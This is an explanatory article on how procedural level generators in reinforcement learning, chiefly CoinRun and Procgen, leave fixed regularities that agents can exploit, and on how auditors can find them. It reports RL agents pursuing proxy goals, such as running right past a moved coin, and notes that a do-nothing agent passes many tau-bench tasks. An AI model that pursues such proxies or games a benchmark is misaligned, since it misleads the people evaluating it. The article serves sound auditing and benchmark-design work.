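# Exploitable regularities in procedural level generators for reinforcement learning

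## What generated levels prevent and what they leave open

A procedural level generator is a program that turns a random seed, which is a number, into a playable level. Reinforcement learning researchers train agents on such levels so that each attempt can bring a new layout and remembering old ones does not help. But the generator follows fixed rules, which can leave some features the same in every level. In CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI built for research, the platforms, pits and enemies differ from level to level, but the coin that the player has to collect is always at the far right. An agent trained on these levels can earn the same score by learning to get the coin or by learning to go right.

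Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The *agent*, now usually a neural network, receives an observation (in CoinRun, a small colour image centred on the player), chooses an action, and sometimes receives a *reward*, a number the designer has tied to desirable outcomes. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. An *episode* is one attempt at a level, which ends when the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, often with later rewards slightly discounted. Training changes the policy to raise the average return on the training levels. The designer can convey the intended behaviour to the agent only through the rewards and the levels, so quirks in the levels matter.

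In CoinRun, a number called the seed fully determines each level. Drawing seeds at random gives every possible level some probability of appearing, and these probabilities together are the generator's *level distribution*. To test an agent on new levels, experimenters exclude some seeds from training. The levels those seeds produce are *held-out levels*, which come from the same generator as the training levels. Two settings in the code define the split. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the first 200 levels of each game for training and an endless stream from level 200 onward for testing.

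### Why designers stopped using fixed levels

For years the common benchmarks, including a large suite of Atari video games, tested an agent in exactly the environment it had trained in (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A high score on such a benchmark may mean that the agent can play the game, or it may reflect *memorization*, which is success that depends on the particular training levels and disappears on others.

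In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained an agent for 60 million steps on one hand-made level of a dungeon game modelled on Zelda, where it eventually averaged 6.97 points out of 8. On the four other hand-made levels it averaged between −0.58 and 0.07. An agent that chose actions at random did better on three of those four.

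In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) measured how much an agent can memorize. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small grid mazes, in which the agent seeks good objects and avoids bad ones, and the best attainable score is always 2.1. In the simplest kind of maze, the best agents reached 2.1 on their training levels every time, whatever the size of the set. Their held-out scores rose from −0.1 to 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 as the training set grew, so the training scores gave no sign that the agents trained on only 10 mazes would do badly on new ones.

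Zhang and colleagues then trained agents on mazes that offered nothing general to learn. Each object's reward had an even chance of having its sign flipped, and the level's seed fixed the outcome. An object worth collecting in one maze could be harmful in the next, so an agent could do well only by remembering which maze it was in. The best agents still averaged training scores of 2.0 or more with up to 1,000 such mazes and 1.2 with 10,000, but their held-out scores were all below zero. Researchers had hoped to expose memorization by adding noise at test time, for example by starting the agent at a random spot or occasionally making it repeat its last action. Zhang and colleagues tried both, and the overfitted agents still scored well on their training levels. They advised keeping training and test levels separate, even when the game itself is noisy.

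### CoinRun and Procgen

A generator makes that separation easy because it can supply as many levels as needed for either side. OpenAI released CoinRun for this purpose in 2018, and *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiments. The player starts at the far left and the single coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for touching the coin. The episode ends when the player touches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

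The team trained nine agents, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and the ninth on an unlimited supply, with a new seed for every episode. Each trained for 256 million steps, and the team repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, estimates that the ninth agent played about 2 million levels, each of them once. The same number of episodes on a fixed set would give roughly 20,000 visits per level for the smallest set and 125 for the largest. The announcement's range of "thousands to millions" of visits is therefore too high by its own figures. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for some of these sets, first for a plain three-layer network and then for a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN.

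| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, held-out | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve almost all of those levels but fail a third of unseen ones. Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting up to about 4,000 training levels, and they could still detect some at 16,000 with the three-layer network. The deeper network needed far fewer levels to close most of the gap between training and test performance. These figures come from 2018 networks and are not a reliable guide to how many levels a present-day agent needs. The method of training on some seeds, testing on others and comparing the results has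 lasted.

Procgen, OpenAI's follow-up, extended the method to 16 games, including CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) designed it to measure both how fast an agent learns and how well it handles new levels. To measure how well agents handle new levels, they recommend training on 500 levels per game and testing on the full level distribution. They usually trained for 200 million steps. An easier setting for laboratories with less computing power uses 200 levels and 25 million steps. They chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalize at around that number, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement. When they varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training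 and test performance.

One experiment in that work comes closest to directly testing the benefit of level generation. Cobbe and colleagues gave the agents a fixed sequence of levels instead of drawing a random level for each episode. Every episode began on the first level, success led to the next one, and any failure ended the episode, much as in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the team then put the levels in random order, scores collapsed, showing that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games beyond the levels they had practiced.

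The protocol became a convention. The organizers of a 2020 NeurIPS competition on Procgen trained each entry in the generalization track on 200 levels per game and tested it on 1,000 random ones (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). Keshari examined twelve Procgen codebases from 2019 to 2025 and found that eleven evaluate on held-out levels (2026, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*). The same reasoning has also been applied outside games. Goldie, Wang and colleagues cite the success of generated levels as the reason they built a generator that can produce billions of research tasks for AI agents, so that agents do not overfit to a short handwritten list (2026, *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*).

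Mohanty and colleagues wrote that each Procgen game "intrinsically requires agents to generalize to never-before-seen situations". That is true of whatever the generator varies.

### What held-out levels cannot detect

The usual measure of memorization is the generalization gap, the average return on the training levels minus the average return on held-out ones. The gap can be small because an agent plays equally badly on both sets. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random has a gap of about zero. Keshari therefore recommends reporting the return of random play on both sets beside the gap. In Heist, a Procgen game about keys and locks, agents trained for 8 million steps averaged 2.88 on held-out levels, against 3.15 for random play, a difference well within the noise.

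That check catches an agent that has learned nothing, but not one that has learned the wrong thing from a feature common to all levels. The training and held-out levels are both random draws from the level distribution Λ, and V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. If the policy does not depend on which levels are in the training set, its average scores on the two sets both estimate the mean of V(π; θ) over Λ and differ only by chance. Fitting the policy to particular training levels makes the averages diverge. A feature present on every level adds equally to both averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

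A *generator regularity* is a feature that is constant or predictable across all the levels a generator makes, though the task does not require it. A larger training set does not protect against it, because the extra levels have the feature too. This applies even to the unbounded set in the CoinRun study, whose levels come from the same Λ as the smaller sets.

Suppose three CoinRun agents are trained on a set of levels that includes seed 41 but not seed 9,000. The first memorizes seed 41, so it recognizes the background and crates and repeats the jumps that worked before. On seed 9,000 it falls into the first pit. The second learns to jump over pits, dodge saws and keep going right. It finishes both levels because the coin is at the end of each. The third learns to look for the coin and go to it, and it also finishes both levels. Testing on held-out levels reveals the first agent's memorization,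 but the other two get the same score. Telling those two apart requires a level that the generator never makes, such as the terrain of seed 9,000 with the coin on a ledge near the start, off the path of an agent that runs right.

The 98.3 percent in the last row of the table is good evidence that the deeper network could cross terrain it had never seen, but it doesn't indicate whether the coin influenced its decisions. Real agents have behaved like the second agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin after training, and their agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

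Here, "go right" is a *proxy goal*, a goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one on the training levels but differs from it elsewhere. A *distinguishing level* is one on which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less than pursuing the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a threshold C. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes the proxy. The ordinary CoinRun generator makes only non-distinguishing levels for "go right", so a held-out set from that generator contains no distinguishing levels either.

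*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites. The training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new settings, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. Generated levels are designed to provide that diversity. When the coin moves, an agent trained on thousands of levels can still run competently but to the wrong place, whereas one that has merely memorized its levels will struggle. Generating levels to prevent memorization therefore helps create the conditions for goal misgeneralization, though the two prerequisites do not guarantee it.

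Agents can also fail on levels from outside the generator because they lack the skill to play them. In Frogs, a road-and-river crossing game, one of the agents that Justesen and colleagues trained on generated levels won 57 percent of the hardest generated test levels but none of the five designed by people. They describe such results as overfitting "on a higher level", to the generator's distribution. One of the five levels has a river on the player's starting row, which their generator never produces, but they could not fully explain the other four defeats. The goal is at the top of the screen in every level, so the agent probably lacked the skill for the human-designed levels rather than pursuing a different goal.

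Agents can also keep their skills in new levels while their goals remain ambiguous. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes that were new in every episode. Most of the agents were then trained again with a different object. Afterwards, the agents were placed in mazes with two objects, and the study recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally counted for more than colour, although the training object had always had both and the reward had never favoured either. The endless supply of mazes had left open which feature the agents would follow, so this preference came from the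 learning process.

Standard Procgen makes such questions hard for an auditor to answer because a seed is an arbitrary number. Changing it changes everything the generator varies at once, but nothing the generator holds fixed. Kirk and colleagues observe that an experimenter who can only choose seeds controls only the number of training levels. Testing a single feature requires either labelling the levels after they are generated or searching the generator's code for the parameter responsible. Kirk and colleagues recommend that designers of new environments combine random generation with features that the experimenter can set by hand.

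## Listing what a generator keeps fixed

Before anyone trains an agent, an auditor can read the generator's code and measure a large sample of its levels to list the features that are constant or predictable. The auditor also marks which of these features are generator regularities.

### Reading the code and sampling levels

According to *Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation of OpenAI's suite, the code specific to each game often takes up fewer than 300 lines. An auditor can look there for the lines that place the player, the rewards and the hazards, and check whether each position is a constant, a random draw or a calculation from something already placed. Calculated positions are easy to miss because they change from level to level while the relation behind them stays the same.

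Sampling levels is still necessary, since rules can combine to produce patterns that nobody explicitly coded. Cobbe and colleagues explain in the Procgen paper that the games generally place objects uniformly at random over the valid locations. If a layout rule leaves most of the open floor in the lower half of the level, uniform placement will put most objects there. Reading the code, however, reveals special cases too rare to turn up in a sample.

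The Procgen documentation also shows how to export a variable from the game code to Python, such as the number of keys the player holds in Heist. An auditor could export the size of the level and the positions of the start, rewards and hazards in the same way, and record them at the first step of a few thousand levels. If a feature is the same in all of n randomly drawn levels, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it differs in fewer than about 3/n of all levels, which is 0.1 percent for a sample of 3,000.

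A useful table gives each object's position relative to the edges of the level, the start and the other objects, because absolute coordinates can hide a regularity from the auditor. In CoinRun, the coin's horizontal coordinate varies a good deal because levels differ in the number and length of their sections. The regularity appears only in the coin's distance from the right-hand end of the level, where Langosco and colleagues note that the coin always sits next to a wall.

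The list should also include appearance. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then put them in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went to the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces this result and traces it to the colour channel through which the agent had learned to detect its goal.

An auditor needs judgement and a written statement of the task to decide which constants the task requires. For each constant, the auditor can ask whether a level without it would still be a fair example of the task. In CoinRun, the player could just as well collect a coin in the middle of the level, so the task does not require the coin's usual position. It does require gravity, because without gravity there would be no pits to jump over. Some cases depend on how the task is worded. In the Frogs game that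 Justesen and colleagues used, the goal is always in the top row. If the task is to cross the road and the river, the goal has to be on the far side, but if the task is to reach the goal wherever it is, the goal's position in the top row is a regularity.

### Fixed features in Procgen's default games

Cobbe and colleagues describe the placement rules of all 16 Procgen games. The table lists rules that make something constant or predictable in the default versions. The last column lists what an agent could exploit, inferred from each rule rather than from observed behaviour.

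| Game | What the generator keeps fixed or predictable | What an agent could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right | Going right without looking for the coin |
| Ninja | The mushroom that earns the reward is at the end of the level | Reaching the end without looking for the mushroom |
| Climber | The last platform always has a star | Climbing to the top without looking for stars |
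| Leaper | Road lanes come before water lanes, and levels with more of one tend to have more of the other | Guessing the width of the river from that of the road |
| CaveFlyer | The generator removes paths that do not lead to the goal | Following any open passage onward |
| Jumper | The generator removes such paths here too, and a compass on the screen shows the direction and distance to the carrot | Following the passage or the compass without looking for the carrot |
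| Chaser | The three large stars are in different quadrants | Looking for the next star in a new quadrant |
| Miner | Nothing starts next to the player, and the numbers of boulders and diamonds are roughly constant | Making the first move without checking for boulders |

Some of these features are more worrying than others. In CoinRun and Ninja, the agent can collect the whole reward without recognizing the object that triggers it. Climber's rule is less exploitable. An agent that climbs without regard to stars will reach the last one, but the game also rewards each star along the way and gives a larger reward for collecting them all, so in ordinary levels the agent loses reward whenever it misses a star. The correlation in Leaper only helps an agent predict what lies ahead, and it is hard to see what wrong goal an agent could learn from it.

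Maze, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, provides a contrast. Cobbe and colleagues mention no constraint on the cheese, so the usual rule of random placement applies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later support this reading, recounting that researchers had to modify the game to always place the cheese near the top-right corner.

Maze still has regularities when the cheese is placed at random. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects every pair of cells by exactly one route, so there are no loops. Given enough time, a player who keeps one hand on the wall of such a maze will walk down every corridor and find the cheese without looking for it. An auditor who recorded only the position of the cheese would miss this regularity.

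### Where the regularities come from

Many of these rules help ensure that the player can finish the level. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 percent of levels in each Procgen game are solvable. In Ninja and Climber, the generator adds platforms one at a time, each within reach of the player, which guarantees a route. Jumper never puts two obstacles side by side, because they could block the way. Climber's guaranteed final star probably has a similar purpose. The other stars appear near the platforms with fixed probabilities, so without the final one some levels would have no stars.

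Every platform on Ninja's route is reachable, so the level would be solvable with the mushroom on any of them. Solvability therefore does not explain why the generator puts it at the end. That placement makes the player cross the whole level, and it follows the conventions of platform games. CoinRun also follows these conventions, imitating games such as *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

Designers also tune levels so that existing agents can learn them. Cobbe and colleagues adjusted Procgen's difficulty until their baseline agents made significant progress within 200 million steps. They also wanted agents to manage with little memory and without extra rewards for exploring. Pruning the dead ends in CaveFlyer and Jumper serves this aim, because an agent without memory cannot recall which passages it has tried and could keep going back into the same dead end. The optional memory variants of these games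 leave the dead ends in. Justesen and colleagues suspect that their agent learned to navigate more easily in Frogs than in their other games because the goal is always at the top of the screen.

A second game in the CoinRun paper suggests how much more training an agent can need without such help. In CoinRun-Platforms, Cobbe and colleagues scattered several coins at random across the platforms, so the agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack. They gave the agent a network with memory and trained it for 2 billion steps, against 256 million for CoinRun, but training had not fully converged. With an unlimited supply of levels, convergence took about 6 billion steps. The levels are also larger and have moving monsters, so coin placement accounts for only part of the extra training.

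Controlling difficulty can itself create regularities. The CoinRun generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. A level's length is therefore a clue to how dangerous it is. The correlated lanes in Leaper may have a similar origin, since they make a level consistently short or long, but Cobbe and colleagues do not explain them.

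*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes MultiRoom-N4-Random, a task in the MiniGrid suite of small grid worlds, whose levels have one to four rooms. The generator places the agent and the goal at random positions within their rooms, but it always starts the agent in the room furthest from the goal. This makes the number of rooms a good measure of difficulty, because the agent has to pass through all of them. It also means that an agent can succeed by moving on to the next room until none are left, and only then looking for the goal.

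Justesen and colleagues saw an agent whose behaviour seemed to reflect this kind of pacing. In one of their training schemes, levels became harder after each win and easier after each loss. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems while dodging bullets, the agent never reached the hardest levels and spent much of its time moving back and forth around the starting point. They think the most likely reason is that easy levels have gems close to the start.

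Other regularities exist because a constant is the simplest thing to write. The Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments*, the official guide to building MiniGrid tasks, puts the goal in the bottom-right corner and, by default, starts the agent in the top-left. The dividing wall, door and key also have fixed coordinates, so with the default settings every episode has the same layout. That is reasonable for a lesson, but a designer who copies the code and randomizes only the walls will keep the fixed goal.

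Some of MiniGrid's ready-made tasks follow the same pattern. The Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page describes levels in which the agent has to get past walls or streams of lava to reach a green square in the opposite corner of the room. The barriers vary, but each lava stream has one safe crossing point, so there is always a route. *Lava Gap* also puts the goal in the opposite corner. An agent can solve either task by heading for that corner, even if it has learned nothing about green squares. MiniGrid doesn't require a fixed goal, and in *Four Rooms* both the agent and the goal start in random places.

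Regularities can also spread when one suite borrows tasks from another. MiniHack, a suite based on the dungeon game NetHack, includes versions of MiniGrid's Crossing tasks, with the goal still in the opposite corner. Regularities can persist because changing a generator can make published results harder to reproduce. In about 7 percent of Procgen's Jumper levels, a bug starts the player on top of an obstacle or the goal, and the episode ends after one action. The Procgen documentation lists this among several known problems that the maintainers decided not to fix for that reason. Moving CoinRun's coin would also disrupt comparisons with published results.

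### Putting a number on predictability

An auditor who has tabulated the positions can summarize how predictable they are with *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome. If the goal is in cell i with probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If a goal is equally likely to be in any cell of a 100-cell room, the entropy of its position is H = log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If it is always in the same cell, H = 0. If it is in its usual cell in 98 percent of levels and equally likely to be in any of the other 99 cells in the remaining 2 percent, H is about 0.27 bits, or 4 percent of the figure for the fully random goal. Whether the goal has moved contributes 0.14 bits, and where it has moved to contributes 0.02 × log₂ 99, or 0.13 bits.

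An object's position can have high entropy and still be predictable from something else in the level. If the agent starts in a random corner and the goal is always in the opposite one, the goal's position has an entropy of 2 bits. But the agent's starting corner determines the goal's position, so the position's *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty that remains once the start is known, is zero. Justesen and colleagues' Solarfox generator has this kind of regularity. It places gems in one half or one quarter of the map and copies the pattern to the rest, so the gems in that part determine the positions of all the others.

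Relations between positions take more data to measure. With 100 possible starts and 100 possible goals there are 10,000 pairs, and if all are equally likely their joint entropy is 13.29 bits. A sample of 2,000 levels can contain at most 2,000 different pairs, so the estimate cannot exceed 10.97 bits, and the positions will look related even if they are independent. One remedy is to shuffle the goals among the sampled levels and calculate the entropy again. Shuffling destroys any real relation, so only a clear difference between the two entropies is evidence that the positions are related.

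Low entropy is a reason to test for a shortcut, but it isn't enough to predict whether an agent will use the regularity, because that also depends on the network and the training method. Entropy doesn't take reward into account either. Moving CoinRun's coin to a spot that every player running right will touch raises the entropy, but an agent can still get the reward by running right. The 2 percent of levels with a moved goal may or may not be enough to change what the agent learns, and the only way to find out is to train it.

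### Mapping a generator's whole output

Game researchers survey generators using *expressive range analysis*, which they developed mainly to check that a generator's levels are varied. Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead introduced the method in 2010. Researchers score many levels on a few measures and plot the results. Crowded areas of the plot show what the generator tends to make, and empty areas show what it rarely or never makes. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) lists three of Smith and Whitehead's measures, which are linearity (how closely the ground follows a straight line), leniency (how forgiving the level is) and density (how much the level contains). For more than two measures, researchers use corner plots, which show each measure separately and every pair together.

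*Learning Constructive Primitives for Online Level Generation and Real-time Content Adaptation* (2015) applies the method to 200 levels from each of several *Super Mario Bros.* generators. The generator it proposes covered the widest range in leniency and density. An area may be empty because that combination of values is impossible. For example, *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) discusses a map of Mario scenes that has gaps because the features on its axes depend on one another.

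The usual measures can miss the regularities an audit is meant to find. CoinRun could score as highly varied in linearity, leniency and density even though its coin is always at the far right. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) argues that the analysis is only as useful as its measures are relevant, and that most studies plot just two. *The Right Variety* (2023) is about how to choose them. An auditor can use the same technique with different axes. For example, if the goal's distance from the end of the level were plotted against its distance from the start, CoinRun's levels would fall on a single line.

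Justesen and colleagues used another approach that does not require choosing measures in advance. For each of four games, they took 1,000 levels generated at the highest difficulty and the five human-designed levels, and recorded the type of tile in each square. They then used principal component analysis to reduce this data to two dimensions and a clustering algorithm to group similar levels. The resulting maps show how closely the human-designed levels resemble the generated ones, and the table lists this resemblance alongside the scores of agents trained on generated levels.

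| Game | Average score, hardest generated levels | Average score, human-designed levels | Human-designed levels on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 32.43 | 28.39 | In two of the three clusters |
| Zelda | 4.38 | 1.39 | In the only cluster |
| Boulderdash | 8.32 | 6.97 | All far from the only cluster |
| Frogs | 0.57 | 0.00 | Four near one small cluster, one far from all |

The agents for the first three games trained at the highest difficulty throughout, while the Frogs agents trained on levels that adapted to their performance. Maximum scores differ between the generated and human-designed levels, so the comparison is rough, and the Solarfox figures come from a single trained agent. Even so, the contrast between games is large. The Solarfox agent did almost as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones, unlike the Frogs agents.

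Justesen and colleagues conclude that success on human-designed levels depends heavily on the design of the generator, but their maps only partly support this. The human-designed Zelda levels fell inside the cluster of generated levels, yet scores dropped by two thirds. In Boulderdash, a game of digging for gems under falling rocks, the human-designed levels were all distant outliers, yet the agents kept most of their score, which was already low. Overall similarity in tile arrangement was therefore a poor predictor of how well the agents would do. Each game also had only one generator, so the evidence comes from comparing games that differ in many other ways. A more direct test would train agents on two generators for the same game and compare them on the same human-designed levels.

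## Measuring the score available without looking at the level

An auditor who has listed the fixed features still needs to measure how much reward an agent can get from them. They can do this by training a policy that cannot see the level. The policy's score on fresh levels is the *blind baseline*. A blind policy cannot tell levels apart, so it can only learn behaviour that works well on average across all of them.

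### Procgen's minimum scores

Cobbe and colleagues used blind policies to set the bottom of Procgen's scoring scale. To combine results from games with different rewards, they convert the raw return R in each game to a normalized one:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_max is the highest score an agent can get, or an estimate of it. R_min is the score of a policy trained on masked observations. In CoinRun, where R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, a raw score of 8 gives a normalized score of (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. Dividing by the maximum alone would give 0.8, which includes credit for what a policy can do without seeing the level. The table shows the constants for seven of the games, each of which has the same maximum on the easy and hard settings.

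| Game | Blind score, hard | Blind score, easy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Maze | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Heist | 2 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Ninja | 2 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Jumper | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Climber | 1 | 2 | 12.6 |
| BigFish | 0 | 1 | 40 |

Procgen's default agents have no memory and see one frame at a time. With the frame masked, such an agent receives the same input at every step, so it can learn only one fixed set of probabilities over its 15 actions. In CoinRun, the obvious choice is to run and jump to the right. A score of 5 out of 10 means the blind policy finishes about half the levels.

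### What high and low blind scores mean

The blind score in Maze is almost as high as in CoinRun, although the generator places the cheese at random. This is probably because many mazes are tiny. Their sizes range uniformly from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, so if every whole number is equally likely, about 30 percent are 9 by 9 or smaller. In a maze that small, an agent can reach the cheese by luck. Luck may also explain why the blind scores in most of these games are higher on the easy setting.

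Comparing a blind policy's score with that of random play helps show where the score comes from. If the blind policy does no better than random play, its score comes from levels that are easy to finish by accident. If training raises its score well above random play, the policy has found something the levels have in common, such as a direction that usually leads to reward.

A low blind score does not show that a generator is free of exploitable regularities. Ninja always places the mushroom at the end of the level, the same kind of regularity as in CoinRun, yet its blind score on the hard setting is only 2. That is no higher than in Heist, a game with keys and locks. A Ninja player has to jump between narrow ledges and avoid bombs, which is hard to do blind. An agent that can see the ledges but ignores the mushroom could still collect the full reward. The blind baseline therefore misses proxy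 goals that take skill to pursue, which are the ones that matter in goal misgeneralization.

### Replaying actions without looking

A blind policy can do more if it knows how many steps have passed, because it can follow a planned sequence of actions. Such a policy is *open-loop*, meaning that its actions don't depend on its observations. Procgen's games are deterministic once the seed is set, so a recorded sequence that solves a level will solve it every time. Replaying the sequence on the same level therefore shows only that an agent could succeed there by memory. On new levels, the sequence can earn reward only through features that the layouts share.

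Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained open-loop policies on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles in which each agent controls one unit of an army. SMAC has no level generator, and each battle always starts with the same units in the same places. The open-loop agents received only the time step and the identity of the unit they controlled. In at least four battles, they won as often as agents that observed the game. The team failed to train a good open-loop policy in only four of the 14 battles.

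The results also depended on the training algorithm. In a battle called 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop agents learned nothing when trained with MAPPO but did well with QMIX. A low blind score can thus mean that training failed to find a sequence that works. An auditor should treat the score as a lower bound and try more than one algorithm.

Ellis and colleagues also examined QMIX agents that could see. They trained a second network to reproduce the agents' estimates of future reward with some or all of the input features blanked out. When that network received only the time step, its typical error was 5 to 10 percent of the average estimate for most of a battle, so what the agents saw had little effect on their estimates.

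The new benchmark, SMACv2, draws random unit types and starting positions for every battle. The open-loop policy did not learn a good strategy in any of the new battles, even where agents that could see often won. Blanking out all the features added an error of at least 12 percent of the average estimate in every new battle tested, compared with at most 7 percent in the original battles.

Randomizing the starts removed the score available to blind agents, but SMACv2 still has regularities. In one of its two layouts, the enemies' starting positions mirror the agents' own. When the sides are equal in number, they also have the same types of unit. An agent that can see its allies could therefore infer where the enemies start and which types they are. An open-loop test cannot detect this, because an open-loop policy doesn't see its allies.

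### Hiding part of the picture

An auditor can also hide just one part of the observation. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with *Sonic the Hedgehog*, using 47 training levels, 11 test levels and a reward for progress to the right. They first made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, as well as clouds and background textures, which move backward as Sonic runs forward.

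The team then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the same target as agents that saw the whole screen. When they blacked out only the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a simple network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

Song and colleagues use the term *observational overfitting* for an agent's reliance on parts of the observation that don't affect how the game works. The Sonic agents could use the timer as a cue because they played the same levels repeatedly, so relying on it lowers their score on new levels. Reliance on scrolling clouds is harder to detect. If the background moves with the player in the same way on every level, it is a generator regularity, and an agent that uses it to judge progress may score just as well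 on held-out levels.

How much an agent can extract from a masked observation also depends on its network. Song and colleagues built artificial tasks in which one part of the observation, f(s), shows the state s the same way on every level, and the other part, g_θ(s), scrambles it differently for each level θ. An agent that sees only g_θ(s) has to memorize each level's scrambling. In a simple control task, the most basic of three networks memorized 30 levels but not 50, while the largest could not memorize even two. The networks auditors test should therefore include the one that users of the generator are likely to train.

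If the auditor trains an agent with part of the picture hidden, its score shows how much reward is available from the rest. Hiding that part only after training tests whether this particular agent relies on it, but a drop in score is ambiguous because the agent may respond badly to a black rectangle it has never seen before.

For regularities like those in CoinRun and Ninja, the most useful object to hide is the one that gives the reward. An agent trained with an invisible coin can still see the pits and saws, so its score measures how well it can do with movement skills and a predictable coin position. The auditor also has to hide anything else that reveals the object's position. In Jumper, for example, hiding the carrot achieves little if the compass still points to it.

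### Value estimates that track the steps left

Many training algorithms also produce a *value estimate*, a prediction of the reward still to come. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two Ninja levels whose opening screens show the same situation against different backgrounds. The best action in both is to move right, but the agent took 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. At Procgen's usual discount of 0.999 per step, a reward of 10 is worth 9.76 after 24 steps and 9.51 after 50, so the opening screen of the shorter level has a slightly higher true value.

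An agent trained on 200 levels gave the shorter level a higher value from the opening screen. It could have known which level was shorter only by recognizing the level from details such as the background. When Raileanu and Fergus followed the agent through a whole level, its value estimate rose almost linearly with each step, which suggests that it had memorized how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern.

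They argue that this memorization harms the policy when a single network produces both the values and the actions. Agents trained on more levels had less accurate value estimates but did better on new levels. That correlation is weak evidence, since the number of levels could explain both trends. A better test moved the value estimates to a separate network and trained the policy network to predict how much better each action is than the agent's usual behaviour. This improved test scores in all four games used for the comparison.

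An auditor can also check value estimates on held-out levels. If the estimates at the first screen reflect a level's length only on training levels, the agent has memorized those levels. If they also do so on held-out levels, the first screen must contain information about length. In CoinRun, where length and danger are linked, the visible obstacles could provide that information.

### Baselines in recent agent benchmarks

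Some developers of benchmarks for language-model agents now run similar tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. The tasks it passed contain impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and τ-bench counts them as solved if nothing has changed by the end. Only 6 percent of the retail tasks are like this. The paper's checklist of what a benchmark should report includes the results of trivial agents.

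*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people might delegate to an agent with access to several online services, reports that an agent sending one fixed reply and using no tools succeeds on none of 397 validation tasks. This rules out the fault in τ-bench, but a script that performs the most common actions might still pass some tasks.

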